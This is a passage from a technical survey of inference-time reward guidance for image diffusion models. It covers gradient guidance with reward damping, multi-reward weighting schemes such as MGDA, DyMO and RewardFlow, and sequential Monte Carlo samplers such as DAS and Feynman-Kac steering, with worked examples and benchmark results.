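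|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

Guidance is nearly right when the tilt is weak, but with a stronger tilt the mean overshoots the best point and almost all the variety disappears. This over-optimisation occurs even though the reward is simple and has no flaws to exploit. The usual clean-image estimate does no better here. It gives the same average push as a single draw because the spread of the possible outcomes doesn't depend on x_t.

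The benefit of extra draws grows very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the outcomes with k draws and with one draw differ by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 draws to 64 raises that limit by 41%.

The cause is that guidance pushes too hard while the outcome is still uncertain. If v_t is the variance of the finished image given x_t, the exact push in this example is smaller than the guided one by the factor

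lambda_t = 1 / (1 + 2 v_t / alpha)

*Reward damping* multiplies the gradient by this factor. It is a form of tempering, in which the reward counts little at the noisy early steps and fully by the end. With a base variance of 1 and alpha = 0.1, lambda_t is about 0.05 at the start, 0.09 when a flow model's input is half noise, and 0.80 when the input is one tenth noise. A constant reduction in strength can't replace damping, because the required correction changes from step to step. Damping adds no computation, but nobody knows the right variance for real images, so users must tune it by hand.

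The same algebra applies to a weighted sum of several such rewards, each with its own best point, because the sum is also quadratic. The same damping factor is therefore right for every reward in the sum. This factor depends on how sharply the total curves, so adding a sharply peaked reward requires more damping of all the rewards.

Dandapanthula and Boffi then tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. One reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. For a picture of a welder, plain guidance raised the score by removing the welder, while damped guidance scored highly and kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, plain guidance produced flat blue images without the artist and candles the prompt asked for, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the artist stayed visible in candlelight, and the fox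 stayed orange against a blue background.

ImageReward led to subtler failures. Plain guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and ignored a request for a split scene showing a miner above and below ground, while damped guidance included both. These are individual pictures rather than averages over many prompts, but they match the calculation. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge that damping reduced the problem at least as well as using eight draws per step did.

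Guidance also can't shift samples between separate groups of images, and damping doesn't correct this. Suppose the base model's outputs form two distant clusters of equal size, and the reward is 0 throughout one and −R throughout the other. The exact tilt puts a share of 1 / (1 + exp(−R / alpha)) in the better cluster. Guidance leaves the share at one half however large R is, because the reward is constant within each cluster and its gradient there is zero. Generating n guided images and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the chance of getting an image from the better cluster to 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

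On FLUX.1, the reward was a vision-language model's confidence that a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Damping improved the score slightly, while picking the best of several runs improved it substantially. With several rewards, the same weakness means that a run heading for a striking picture of the wrong thing will usually make the picture more striking without correcting what it shows. Goyal and colleagues therefore combine gradients with selection among candidates.

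### Alternatives to the clean-image estimate

One way to avoid scoring blurry intermediate images is to change only the starting noise and score the finished image. *ReNO* (2024) does this for one-step generators. It generates an image, computes a weighted sum of several rewards, and follows the gradient of that sum with respect to the starting noise to find noise that scores higher. Then it repeats. A term that depends only on the noise regularises the search, and a cap on the gradient's norm prevents large jumps.

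Other methods apply the idea to multi-step generators. DOODL and D-Flow optimise the initial noise, and Direct Noise Optimization (DNO, 2025) can also optimise the noise added during generation. As Jeon and Kim (2026) point out in *RadAG*, every update then requires a full generation and a backward pass through it.

Noise optimisation looks for one high-scoring image instead of sampling from the tilted distribution, so when the rewards are combined in a weighted sum, it never picks a balanced image where the Pareto front curves inward. It can also improve some scores at the expense of others. In Xie and Gong's comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.5, direct noise optimisation (DNO) raised HPSv2 from 0.234 to 0.259 and the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 5.60, but lowered ImageReward from 0.17 to −0.32 and PickScore from 20.7 to 20.1.

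A newer method keeps the step-by-step approach but follows a quantity that is easier to estimate. The exact value V takes the logarithm of an average, and a logarithm turns random errors in the average into a systematic bias. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, follow the gradient of the plain expected reward instead. They draw k possible finished images y_j, and shift the step in proportion to

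(1/k) Σ_j r(y_j) · ∇ log p(y_j | x_t)

The gradient in this formula shows how to change x_t to make y_j a more likely outcome, and the reward sets the weight of that outcome. The estimate is unbiased for any k if the draws are exact. In practice, fast approximate draws reintroduce some bias.

The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so the direction for a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of the directions for each reward. This isn't true of the exact value V.

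The drawback of steepest guidance is that it does not target the tilted distribution. Takakura and colleagues tested it on two clusters of numbers, with a reward of 10 for landing in the right-hand one. It reliably produced numbers in that cluster, but they did not follow the tilted distribution. A regularised version, which adds extra noise and a pull towards the base model, came close to doing so.

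For the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", steepest guidance on FLUX.1 raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66, while SVDD, which selects among candidates, reached 0.92. In the same experiments, Takakura and colleagues rewarded blueness, which conflicted with ImageReward. They used ImageReward as a sign of how far the images had drifted from the prompt. At a given level of blueness, the regularised version kept ImageReward higher.

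Jeon and Kim reduce the computation instead. Their method, RadAG, backpropagates the reward gradient only to the attention logits in one late block of the network. These numbers determine how much each part of the image draws on the others. RadAG moves the logits in the direction that lowers the reward and runs the rest of the network again from there to get a worse prediction. It then moves the ordinary prediction away from the worse one. Jeon and Kim prove that, for small changes, the reward of the clean-image estimate rises in proportion to how much the reward fell in the worse prediction. Because RadAG still relies on this estimate, it does not remove the bias that comes from it.

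On the four-step generator FLUX.2-klein-4B, RadAG raised average PickScore from 22.89 to 25.29 over 5,000 prompts. NoiseTilt, the best of the earlier methods tested, reached 24.95. On the older generator SDXL, RadAG did worse than three gradient methods.

Jeon and Kim steered towards one reward at a time. Their method could use a weighted sum of rewards without changes, but RadAG rescales the gradient to a standard size at every step. If the gradients of two rewards pointed in almost opposite directions, they would nearly cancel, and RadAG would enlarge the small remainder until it had as strong an effect as if the two gradients had pointed the same way.

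### When gradients conflict

The gradients of two rewards can point in different directions. Suppose, for example, that a noisy image consists of two numbers, and that the gradient of appeal is (5, 1) and the gradient of prompt match is (−1, 1). Increasing the second number raises both rewards, but increasing the first raises appeal and lowers prompt match.

With equal weights, the combined direction is (2, 1), halfway between the appeal gradient (5, 1) and the prompt match gradient (−1, 1). A small step changes each reward by the dot product of the step and that reward's gradient. Moving by 0.01 × (2, 1) therefore changes appeal by 0.01 × (2 × 5 + 1 × 1) = +0.11 and prompt match by 0.01 × (2 × (−1) + 1 × 1) = −0.01. The equally weighted total rises, but prompt match gets worse even though another direction would improve both rewards.

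The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such a direction. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and *MARBLE* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models on several rewards, cites it. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, the averages lie on the line from (5, 1) to (−1, 1), and the point closest to the origin is (0, 1). A step of 0.01 in this direction raises both rewards by 0.01.

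This works in general. Let d be the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If some gradient g_i had a dot product with d smaller than d's squared length, moving d slightly towards g_i would make it shorter, which contradicts the choice of d. Moving the image along d therefore raises every reward at a rate of at least d's squared length. If d is zero, no direction improves all the rewards at once, as when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and MGDA adds no reward guidance.

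In the example, (0, 1) corresponds to weights of 1/6 on appeal and 5/6 on prompt match. An ordinary weighted sum would also have improved both rewards with any weight on appeal between about 0.13 and 0.33. But weights that improve both rewards at one step may not do so at the next, and MGDA finds suitable weights at each step. In exchange, the user no longer controls the balance, and most of the possible gain in appeal goes unused.

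The direction also depends on the scale of each reward. If prompt match is multiplied by 10, its gradient becomes (−10, 10) and the shortest average becomes about (1.8, 2.9). Both rewards still rise, but most of the benefit now goes to appeal. The rewards therefore still need to be on comparable scales when using MGDA.

In image guidance, MGDA's guarantee that no reward gets worse holds only for very small steps and for rewards computed on the clean-image estimate, so the finished image may still score worse on one of the rewards. MGDA also needs a separate gradient for each reward, which takes one backward pass through the generator per reward if the sampler compares the gradients at x_t.

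Ba and colleagues consider simple weighting, as in *ReNO*, limited when rewards conflict. They describe several remedies that apply during training. Parrot learns from samples that no other sample dominates, CaPO calibrates the rewards against each other, and BalancedPO decides which of two images is better by a vote among the rewards.

### DyMO: prompt content first, preference later

The weights can also change on a schedule during generation, because a diffusion model settles an image's layout before its details. DyMO (Xie and Gong, CVPR 2025) is designed around this order. It combines a human preference reward with a prompt-content term that works even while the image is still noisy.

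The content term uses the network's cross-attention maps, which show where each word of the prompt affects the image. Before generation starts, a language model lists the objects in the prompt and the attributes of each. For "a red car and a blue bench", the maps for "red" and "car" should overlap, while those for "car" and "bench" should not. The loss is the average similarity between the maps of different objects minus the average similarity between each object's map and those of its attributes. Attention maps already have some structure while the clean-image estimate is still blurry, so this loss can guide the layout early in generation.

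The weights then change over the 1,000 noise levels on which the model was trained.

- From level 1,000 down to 800, the attention loss has all the weight.
- Between 800 and 500, the attention loss has weight w and the preference reward has weight 1 − w, where w = 1 − exp(−k · c). Here c is the relative change in the clean-image estimate since the previous step.
- Below 500, the preference reward has all the weight.

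In the middle stage, the weights depend on how much the image estimate is still changing. With k = 10, for example, the attention loss has a weight of 0.63 when the estimate changes by 10% per step and 0.10 when it changes by 1%, so the preference reward becomes the main influence as the layout settles.

Alongside the schedule, DyMO adds noise back and repeats a step several times, with more repeats when the gradient is large. It also sets the size of each update by dividing by the squared length of the gradient, so a shorter gradient produces a longer step. This is awkward in the middle stage, because the step grows when the two terms nearly cancel.

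Xie and Gong removed the parts one at a time, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 500 prompts.

| Version | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.73 | 0.234 | 0.17 | 5.34 |
| Full DyMO | 23.07 | 0.276 | 0.72 | 5.83 |
| Without the attention loss | 22.07 | 0.255 | 0.64 | 5.69 |
| Without the preference reward | 20.37 | 0.242 | 0.12 | 5.43 |
| Without the adaptive weight w | 22.34 | 0.266 | 0.67 | 5.71 |
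| Without the adaptive step size | 20.61 | 0.264 | 0.28 | 5.47 |
| One update per noise level | 20.41 | 0.242 | 0.62 | 5.65 |

Removing the adaptive weight loses 8% to 31% of the total gain, depending on the score. The schedule therefore helps, but the adaptive step size matters more on all four scores. Without the adaptive step size, PickScore drops below the base model's level. PickScore is the least independent of the four scores, because the preference model that steered the images was developed from it.

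Yao and colleagues (2026) object that DyMO is aimed at prompt fidelity under a single reward. The design supports their objection, since only the preference term scores a picture. The attention loss measures something inside the network and is there to get the prompt's objects into the image. DyMO is thus evidence that changing weights can help a single reward work despite the blur early in generation, but it offers little evidence about how to balance rewards that conflict over a finished image.

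### RewardFlow: weights that depend on the prompt

*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines up to six rewards to edit existing images or generate new ones. Two measure how well the whole image matches the text, one measures the match region by region, and one measures whether an edited object changes as intended. The fifth is HPSv2. The sixth is higher when a vision-language model assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a question about the image.

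Before sampling, a language model splits the prompt into short instructions. "Remove the cap from the person and add sunglasses" becomes one instruction about the cap and another about the sunglasses. The weights come from three numbers for each reward:

- **A starting value, τ_i.** RewardFlow estimates how far the prompt is about adding something, removing something or changing a style. Each of the three has a template of reward weights, and τ_i is the mixture of the templates in those proportions.
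- **A correction, δ_i.** This is the amount by which the reward fell since the previous step, or zero if it rose.
- **A timetable, h_i(t).** This favours rewards for location early and rewards for meaning late.

A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

w_i(t) = exp(β(τ_i + a · δ_i + b · h_i(t))) / Σ_j exp(β(τ_j + a · δ_j + b · h_j(t)))

where a, b and β are constants. If two rewards start out with equal weights and one of them then falls by enough to add 1 to its exponent, its weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73. This resembles the multipliers that Khalafi and colleagues raise during training while a reward is below its minimum level. But RewardFlow reacts to a fall from any level, so it may protect a reward that is already high and ignore one that is low and steady.

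The sampler standardises each reward using its running average and spread, adds up the weighted rewards, and carries the gradient back to the noisy image. It takes large steps when the total reward is low and small steps when it is high. When editing, it also uses a term called a tether to pull the result towards the original image.

The ablation covers only editing. Susladkar and colleagues used a benchmark of 700 images to measure how well the edits matched the text and preserved the rest of the image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures this preservation.

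| Version | Distance (lower is better) | PSNR | Text match, whole image | Text match, edited part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RewardFlow | 7.64 | 32.09 | 29.78 | 27.57 |
| Without changing weights | 8.47 | 30.77 | 29.02 | 27.01 |
| Without splitting the prompt | 9.03 | 31.19 | 27.45 | 26.51 |
| Without the adaptive step size | 9.15 | 31.38 | 28.32 | 26.92 |
| Without the tether | 9.56 | 29.98 | 27.98 | 26.13 |

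Changing the weights improves all four measures. It contributes less than any other part of the method on three of them, but on PSNR it contributes more than splitting the prompt or adapting the step size.

Susladkar and colleagues compared the whole RewardFlow system with *ReNO* on generating images from text. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the generator Flux scored 0.64 alone, 0.72 with *ReNO* and 0.81 with RewardFlow. On the complex prompts of T2I-CompBench, the scores were 0.47, 0.49 and 0.57, in the same order.

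These substantial gains may not come from the weights, since RewardFlow also differs from *ReNO* in how it moves through the denoising steps and in its question-answering reward. That reward closely resembles the part of T2I-CompBench that scores colours, shapes and textures by asking a vision-language model about each object.

### What a changing weight aims at

Guidance has a clear target when the weights are fixed, even if the samples miss it, but changing the weights during generation makes the target unclear. Susladkar and colleagues define a separate target for each noise level, which is the base model's distribution of noisy images at that level, tilted by the weighted sum of rewards used there. Their sampler is a form of Langevin dynamics, which moves uphill on the log density of a target while adding noise, and converges to that target if it runs for long enough.

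RewardFlow's argument has two gaps. First, the dynamics converge to the stated target only if the amount of added noise matches the size of the gradient step. RewardFlow reduces the noise over time, and at half the matching variance the sampler would converge to the square of the target density, which is much more concentrated. Second, RewardFlow uses the flow model's velocity in place of the score of the noisy distribution, which is a different quantity.

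Even without these gaps, the account would not explain what a schedule does. If the sampler settled fully at every noise level, only the last weights would affect the result. DyMO's target would then depend on the preference reward alone, and the attention loss would have no effect. Early weights matter in practice because the sampler moves to the next noise level before it settles, and later steps can't undo the layout.

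If a weight w depends on the image x, the gradient of w(x) · r(x) has one part from the change in the reward and another from the change in the weight. DyMO and RewardFlow use only the reward part, so in general their push is not the gradient of any combined reward. The same is true of MGDA. RewardFlow's correction also depends on the previous step, so two identical noisy images can receive different pushes.

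In an idealised case, we can say exactly which distribution a schedule samples from. Suppose the early steps decide only the layout, the late steps decide only the style, and the sampler is exact within each stage. If prompt match depends only on layout and appeal only on style, then steering by prompt match first and appeal second samples from the ordinary tilted distribution, with full weight on both rewards.

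The equivalence fails when the choices interact. Suppose the base model makes two layouts equally often. The right one scores 1 for prompt match but allows only plain styles, which score 0 for appeal. The wrong one scores 0 for prompt match but always looks striking and scores 1.5 for appeal. At alpha = 0.5, a sampler that uses prompt match early and appeal late picks the right layout 88% of the time. The tilted distribution for the sum of the two rewards gives that layout a probability of only 27%, because the wrong layout has the higher total. A schedule therefore gives priority to whichever reward is used first, and no single pair of fixed weights reproduces that priority for every prompt.

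Tempering avoids this problem by multiplying all the rewards by the same factor lambda_t, which reaches 1 at the final step. This keeps the balance between the rewards fixed and makes the last target the tilted distribution the user asked for. Steering with gradients alone still doesn't produce samples from that distribution, except in simple cases such as the bell curve, but a sampler that carries several candidate images can correct much of the error by copying some and dropping others.

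## Steering by copying and dropping candidate images

Samplers of this kind are based on a statistical method called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). They denoise several images, called particles, in parallel, and from time to time copy the promising ones and drop others. A fixed rule sets each particle's chance of being copied, so that the distribution of the surviving images approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

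### Propose, weight, resample

The rule comes from importance sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the original distribution. The method then resamples from the batch with probabilities proportional to these weights.

In the earlier example of a plain and a striking picture, a typical batch of ten at alpha = 0.5 contains nine plain pictures with weight 1 each and one striking picture with weight 7.4. The second round picks the striking picture 45% of the time, which matches the tilted distribution.

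Applying a strong tilt all at once would give one image nearly all the weight, so SMC reweights in many small stages. It uses a chain of intermediate targets, one per noise level, from pure noise to the tilted distribution. Each denoising step has three parts.

1. **Propose.** Every particle takes one random denoising step, either from the base model or from a guided version of it.
2. **Weight.** Each particle gets a weight that compares the next target with the proposal that produced the step.
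3. **Resample.** The sampler draws a new set of particles of the same size, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Copies of a particle start out identical and drift apart only because later steps add fresh noise.

### Diffusion Alignment as Sampling

Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), which Kim and colleagues presented at the conference ICLR in 2025, combines SMC with reward gradients and tempering. Let R(x_t) = r_w(x̂_0(x_t)) be the weighted sum of the rewards, computed on the clean-image estimate. The intermediate target at step t is

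π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · exp(lambda_t · R(x_t) / alpha)

where p_t is the base model's distribution of noisy images at that step. At the start lambda_T = 0, so the first target is ordinary noise. At step 0, lambda_0 = 1 and the clean-image estimate is the image itself, so the last target is exactly the reward-tilted distribution. The blur of early estimates affects the route to that target but not the target.

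The proposal is a bell curve with a shifted mean:

x_{t−1} ~ Normal(μ(x_t, t) + σ_t² · (lambda_{t−1} / alpha) · ∇R(x_t), σ_t² I)

This is an ordinary guided step with its push multiplied by lambda_{t−1}. Kim and colleagues derive it from the proposal that makes the weights vary least, which is the base model's step reweighted by exp(lambda_{t−1} · R(x_{t−1}) / alpha). Sampling from that proposal is too hard, so they approximate R by a linear function near x_t.

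If p(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the base model's step and m(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the proposal, the weight is

[p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t)] · exp((lambda_{t−1} R(x_{t−1}) − lambda_t R(x_t)) / alpha)

The exponential raises the weight of particles whose tempered reward has risen. The ratio p / m lowers the weight of a particle that the gradient pushed to a place the base model would rarely reach. The formula doesn't contain the densities p_t, which would take a great deal of computation to calculate. SMC allows a choice in how to describe the move from x_{t−1} back to the noisier x_t, and Kim and colleagues choose a description that makes these densities cancel.

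The tempering schedule has one setting, gamma. After k steps,

lambda = min((1 + gamma)^k − 1, 1)

With gamma = 0.008 and 100 denoising steps, lambda is 0.22 after 25 steps, 0.49 after 50, and 0.82 after 75. It reaches 1 after 87 steps. At alpha = 0.005, one extra point of predicted reward multiplies a particle's relative probability in the target distribution by about 5 after the first step and by e²⁰⁰ at the end.

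### One resampling step by hand

Suppose for simplicity that the proposal is the base model. Then p / m = 1, and the weight depends only on the change in tempered reward. Let alpha = 0.1 and let lambda rise from 0.4 to 0.5, a bigger jump than DAS makes in a single step. The table gives four particles' predicted scores for appeal and prompt match, and the resulting particle weights when the user gives appeal a weight of 0.5 or 0.8.

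| Particle | Scores before | Scores after | Weight (0.5 / 0.5) | Share | Weight (0.8 / 0.2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.4) | 6.05 | 27% | 22.65 | 68% |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.6, 1.6) | 9.97 | 44% | 3.60 | 11% |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.0, 1.0) | 6.05 | 27% | 6.05 | 18% |
| 4 | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.61 | 3% | 0.92 | 3% |

With equal reward weights, particle 1's combined score rises from 0.8 to 1.0. Its tempered reward rises from 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50, an increase of 0.18. Dividing that increase by alpha gives 1.8, so the particle's weight is e^1.8, or 6.05. With reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined score rises from 0.92 to 1.36 and the tempered reward rises by 0.312, so the particle's weight is e^3.12, or 22.65.

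The resampling step multiplies each particle's share by four to get its expected number of copies. It then lays these numbers end to end as lengths on a line from 0 to 4, and copies the particles found at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. (A real sampler shifts the four points by a random amount.) At equal weights, the new set is one copy of particle 1, two of particle 2 and one of particle 3. With a weight of 0.8 on appeal, it is three copies of particle 1 and one of particle 3, so particle 2 is dropped even though it led at equal weights.

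Resampling too often fills the set with copies of one image. DAS therefore resamples only when the particle weights become uneven. It measures this by the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This equals 4 when four particles have equal shares and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the example, it is 3.0 with equal reward weights and 2.0 with reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a sampler with a threshold of 2.5 would resample only in the second case. When the sampler doesn't resample, it keeps each particle's weight and multiplies it by that particle's weight from the next step.

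### What the theory guarantees

The reward terms in a particle's weights cancel in pairs over its whole path, leaving exp(r_w(x_0) / alpha). If a blurry early estimate overstates a particle's reward, later steps remove the excess weight.

Kim and colleagues prove that averages over the weighted particles converge to averages under the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. They also show that, when there are many particles, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Their upper bound on the variance of this error is never higher with tempering than without it.

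We can infer very little from these results about a run with four particles. The later correction works only on particles the sampler has kept, so it can't recover one dropped because of a misleading early estimate. Suppose that one starting noise in ten leads to the kind of picture the user wants, and that later steps can't change this. A run with four particles would then miss that kind of picture 66% of the time, and a run with sixteen would miss it 19% of the time.

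The variance result compares two upper bounds, not the variances themselves. The bounds are also far too loose to use, because they contain a term that grows doubly exponentially with the squared width of image space divided by the noise variance.

The proofs also assume bounded rewards, bounded gradients and a bounded space of noisy images. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but Kim and colleagues argue that cutting off its extreme tails would make no practical difference. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a handful of particles is enough.

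### The tempering experiment

Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards the aesthetic score with between 1 and 32 particles, and used ImageReward to check whether the images still matched their prompts. They compared no tempering with three tempering schedules. Two used the formula above, with gamma at 0.008 or 0.024. The schedule with gamma at 0.024 reaches full strength after about 30 steps. The third raised lambda at each step by as much as a target effective sample size allowed.

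Without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With any of the three tempering schedules, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both measures. By one estimate, the noisy images in tempered runs also strayed less from the region of realistic images. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping gamma low and tuning alpha carefully.

The experiment doesn't separate two effects of tempering, because lambda weakens both the gradient push and the reward's influence on the weights. The weaker push may account for much of the benefit, since Dandapanthula and Boffi's reward damping also weakens the gradient early in a run, and it reduced over-optimisation without any copying or dropping.

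In another experiment, Kim and colleagues raised PickScore using 1 to 128 particles. With the same amount of computation, DAS reached higher scores than best-of-N, which generates N independent images and keeps the best. It also beat plain SMC, which had neither gradients nor tempering. Plain SMC gained more from extra computation than best-of-N did, so copying and dropping helped there even without gradients or tempering.

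### DAS with two rewards

Kim and colleagues tested DAS on a weighted sum of two rewards, the aesthetic score and 20 times CLIPScore. They gave the aesthetic score weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and prompts from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. DAS ran with 100 denoising steps, 16 particles and alpha = 0.005.

The baselines were models fine-tuned with either DDPO, Black and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method, or AlignProp, which updates the network by passing the reward gradient back through the denoising steps. With each method, Kim and colleagues trained one model per reward and averaged the two models' weights in varying proportions, a technique called rewarded soups. They also trained directly on the sum of the two rewards, weighted equally. Fine-tuning ran for 200 epochs with batches of 256 images. AlignProp models usually ended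 up producing unrecognisable images, so Kim and colleagues used checkpoints from before that happened.

On a plot of the two average scores, DAS formed a better Pareto front than any baseline. Training directly on the weighted sum did not improve on the front of the averaged models. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS consistently included the dog when the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the baselines sometimes left it out.

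DAS covered a range of trade-offs without any training, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. DAS used 16 particles and about 1,600 evaluations of each reward per run, while the fine-tuned models weren't allowed to generate 16 images and keep the best. The test also didn't include guidance with a single particle or best-of-N on the base model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on the weighted sum at only one weighting, so they didn't compare DAS with directly trained models at the other trade-offs. They plot the results but don't report a hypervolume, and the plot shows only the two rewards that DAS was set to increase.

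### Feynman-Kac steering

DAS needs the gradient of every reward, and it backpropagates the combined gradient through the generator for every particle at every step. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, present Feynman-Kac steering, which does not need gradients. The particles can follow the base model, and the sampler uses the rewards only to choose which particles to copy.

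Singhal and colleagues call the weights potentials. The potentials can take any form as long as their product along a path equals exp(reward / alpha). Singhal and colleagues tried three forms.

- The *difference* potential is exp((R(x_t) − R(x_{t+1})) / alpha), which favours particles whose predicted reward is rising. It is the weight from the worked example with lambda fixed at 1.
- The *max* potential is exp(M / alpha), where M is the particle's highest predicted reward so far.
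- The *sum* potential replaces M with the total of all the particle's predicted rewards so far.

With the max and sum potentials, the final weight divides out the excess so that the product comes out right.

The choice of potential matters when a reward has an upper limit. Singhal and colleagues give ImageReward's range as −2 to 2. A particle that reaches 2 early can't improve further, so the difference potential favours particles whose rewards are still rising. The max potential avoids this. It gave the highest GenEval scores for every generator they tried, but its particles were less varied.

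Variety falls because repeated resampling favors high-scoring particles more strongly than the target does. In the standard set-up, the sampler resamples four times before the final round. A particle whose best score is s throughout accumulates a factor of exp(4s / alpha) over those four rounds, whereas its factor under the target should be exp(s / alpha). The final weight can correct the excess only among the particles that remain.

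The standard set-up uses four particles, 100 denoising steps, alpha = 0.1 and a resampling round every 20 steps, which makes about 20 reward queries per run. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 steered by ImageReward. For runs with four particles, the scores are those of the particle with the highest reward.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
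| Base model | 0.187 | 0.44 | 0.245 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient guidance, one particle | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 s |
| Feynman-Kac steering, four particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 s |
| Feynman-Kac steering with gradients, four particles | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 s |

Best-of-four scored 0.737 on ImageReward, 0.52 on GenEval and 0.265 on HPS. Copying and dropping candidates therefore most improved the score on the reward used for steering, and did not improve the HPS score.

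Singhal and colleagues also report that steering lets a small generator outperform a larger one on some metrics. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.63 on GenEval when steered with four particles. SDXL, with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 0.56 without steering and took longer. The steered smaller model also scored higher on ImageReward, but lower on HPS (0.268 versus 0.289).

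### Selecting the best candidate block by block

*CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) is simpler still. It starts from one noisy image, runs N independent continuations for a block of B steps, keeps the one whose clean-image estimate has the highest reward, and repeats this until the image is finished. CoDe is the same as best-of-N if the block covers the whole run, and the same as SVDD if it covers a single step.

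With N candidates and T steps, the amount of denoising is N × T for any block length B, but the number of reward queries is N × T / B. For 100 steps and 10 candidates, a block length of 5 requires 200 queries, compared with 1,000 for SVDD and 10 for best-of-N. In Singh and colleagues' timings with 500 denoising steps, best-of-N took 267 seconds per image, CoDe took 489 and SVDD took 1,399.

CoDe always keeps the top candidate, so how strongly it tilts the distribution depends on N and B, not on alpha. Short blocks tilt the distribution very strongly. On a toy distribution, SVDD's samples collapsed almost to a single point.

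Singh and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards small JPEG files. Relative to the base model, the reward rose by 23% with best-of-N, 65% with CoDe and 83% with SVDD, while CLIPScore fell by 1%, 5% and 12%. Shorter blocks therefore raised the target reward but reduced fidelity to the prompt, which the selection rule did nothing to preserve.

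CoDe raised the aesthetic score by 27%, close to the 30% gain of the best gradient method in the comparison. Its images stayed much closer to the base model's, with an FID (a statistical distance between two sets of images) 2.6 times the reference value, compared with 7.5 times for the gradient method.

### Choosing better starting noise

All these samplers normally start from random noise, and late in a run it becomes hard to rescue a bad start. The random part of each step shrinks towards the end, and the gradient push shrinks with it because it is proportional to σ_t². Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, therefore spend half of the computation on the starting particles. They draw them from

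p(x_T) · exp(R(x_T) / alpha) / Z

the distribution of starting noise, tilted by the reward of the very first clean-image estimate. This makes sense only if that estimate is already informative. Yoon and colleagues argue that it is for recent generators trained to follow nearly straight paths from noise to image, such as FLUX.

Sampling from this distribution is difficult because FLUX's starting noise consists of 65,536 numbers. The standard approach proposes small random moves and accepts or rejects each one, but in so many dimensions it rejects nearly everything unless the moves are tiny. Ψ-Sampler uses a different kind of move:

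x' = ρ · x + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + c · ∇R(x) / alpha)

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, c is a constant and ρ is below 1. Without the gradient term, x' has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the move turns typical noise into typical noise in any number of dimensions. The accept-or-reject test then has only the reward to judge, and the sampler can take larger steps. Yoon and colleagues used a step size ten times that of the standard method.

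The method was tested on FLUX with the same total computation for every sampler. TDS, which the method builds on, is an SMC sampler that uses gradients but no tempering. Top-K-of-N draws many random starting points and keeps those with the highest predicted reward.

| Method | Layout match (higher is better) | Counting error (lower is better) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 0.417 | 1.804 | 6.853 |
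| DAS | 0.363 | 1.151 | 6.935 |
| Top-K-of-N, then SMC | 0.425 | 1.077 | 6.879 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.467 | 0.850 | 7.012 |

Better starting points helped most with placing objects in given boxes and drawing the right number of them, tasks that rarely succeed from a random start. DAS did worse than TDS on layout. Tempering may be the cause, since it weakens the reward in the early steps, which determine the layout. A schedule that works for a reward about visual appeal may therefore be wrong for one about composition, and DAS applies the same schedule to every reward.

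*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) is also about sampling the starting particles. Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and lets them swap states, which helps them move between separate groups of good solutions.

### Learning a better proposal

When one particle has nearly all the weight, resampling replaces the others with copies of it, so the sampler is in effect running a single particle. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. An ideal proposal would avoid it by giving all particles equal weights. Each step would follow the exact rule, multiplying the base model's probabilities by exp(V(x_{t−1}) / alpha) with the true value V, and the starting noise would be drawn in the same way.

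In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to approximate this factor without changing the generator. They repeat three steps.

1. Run a few particles with the current network, and compute the weight that each complete path still needs.
2. Raise these weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them less extreme. With a power of 0.25, weights of 1 and 10,000 become 1 and 10.
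3. Train the network to make the paths with high weights more likely.

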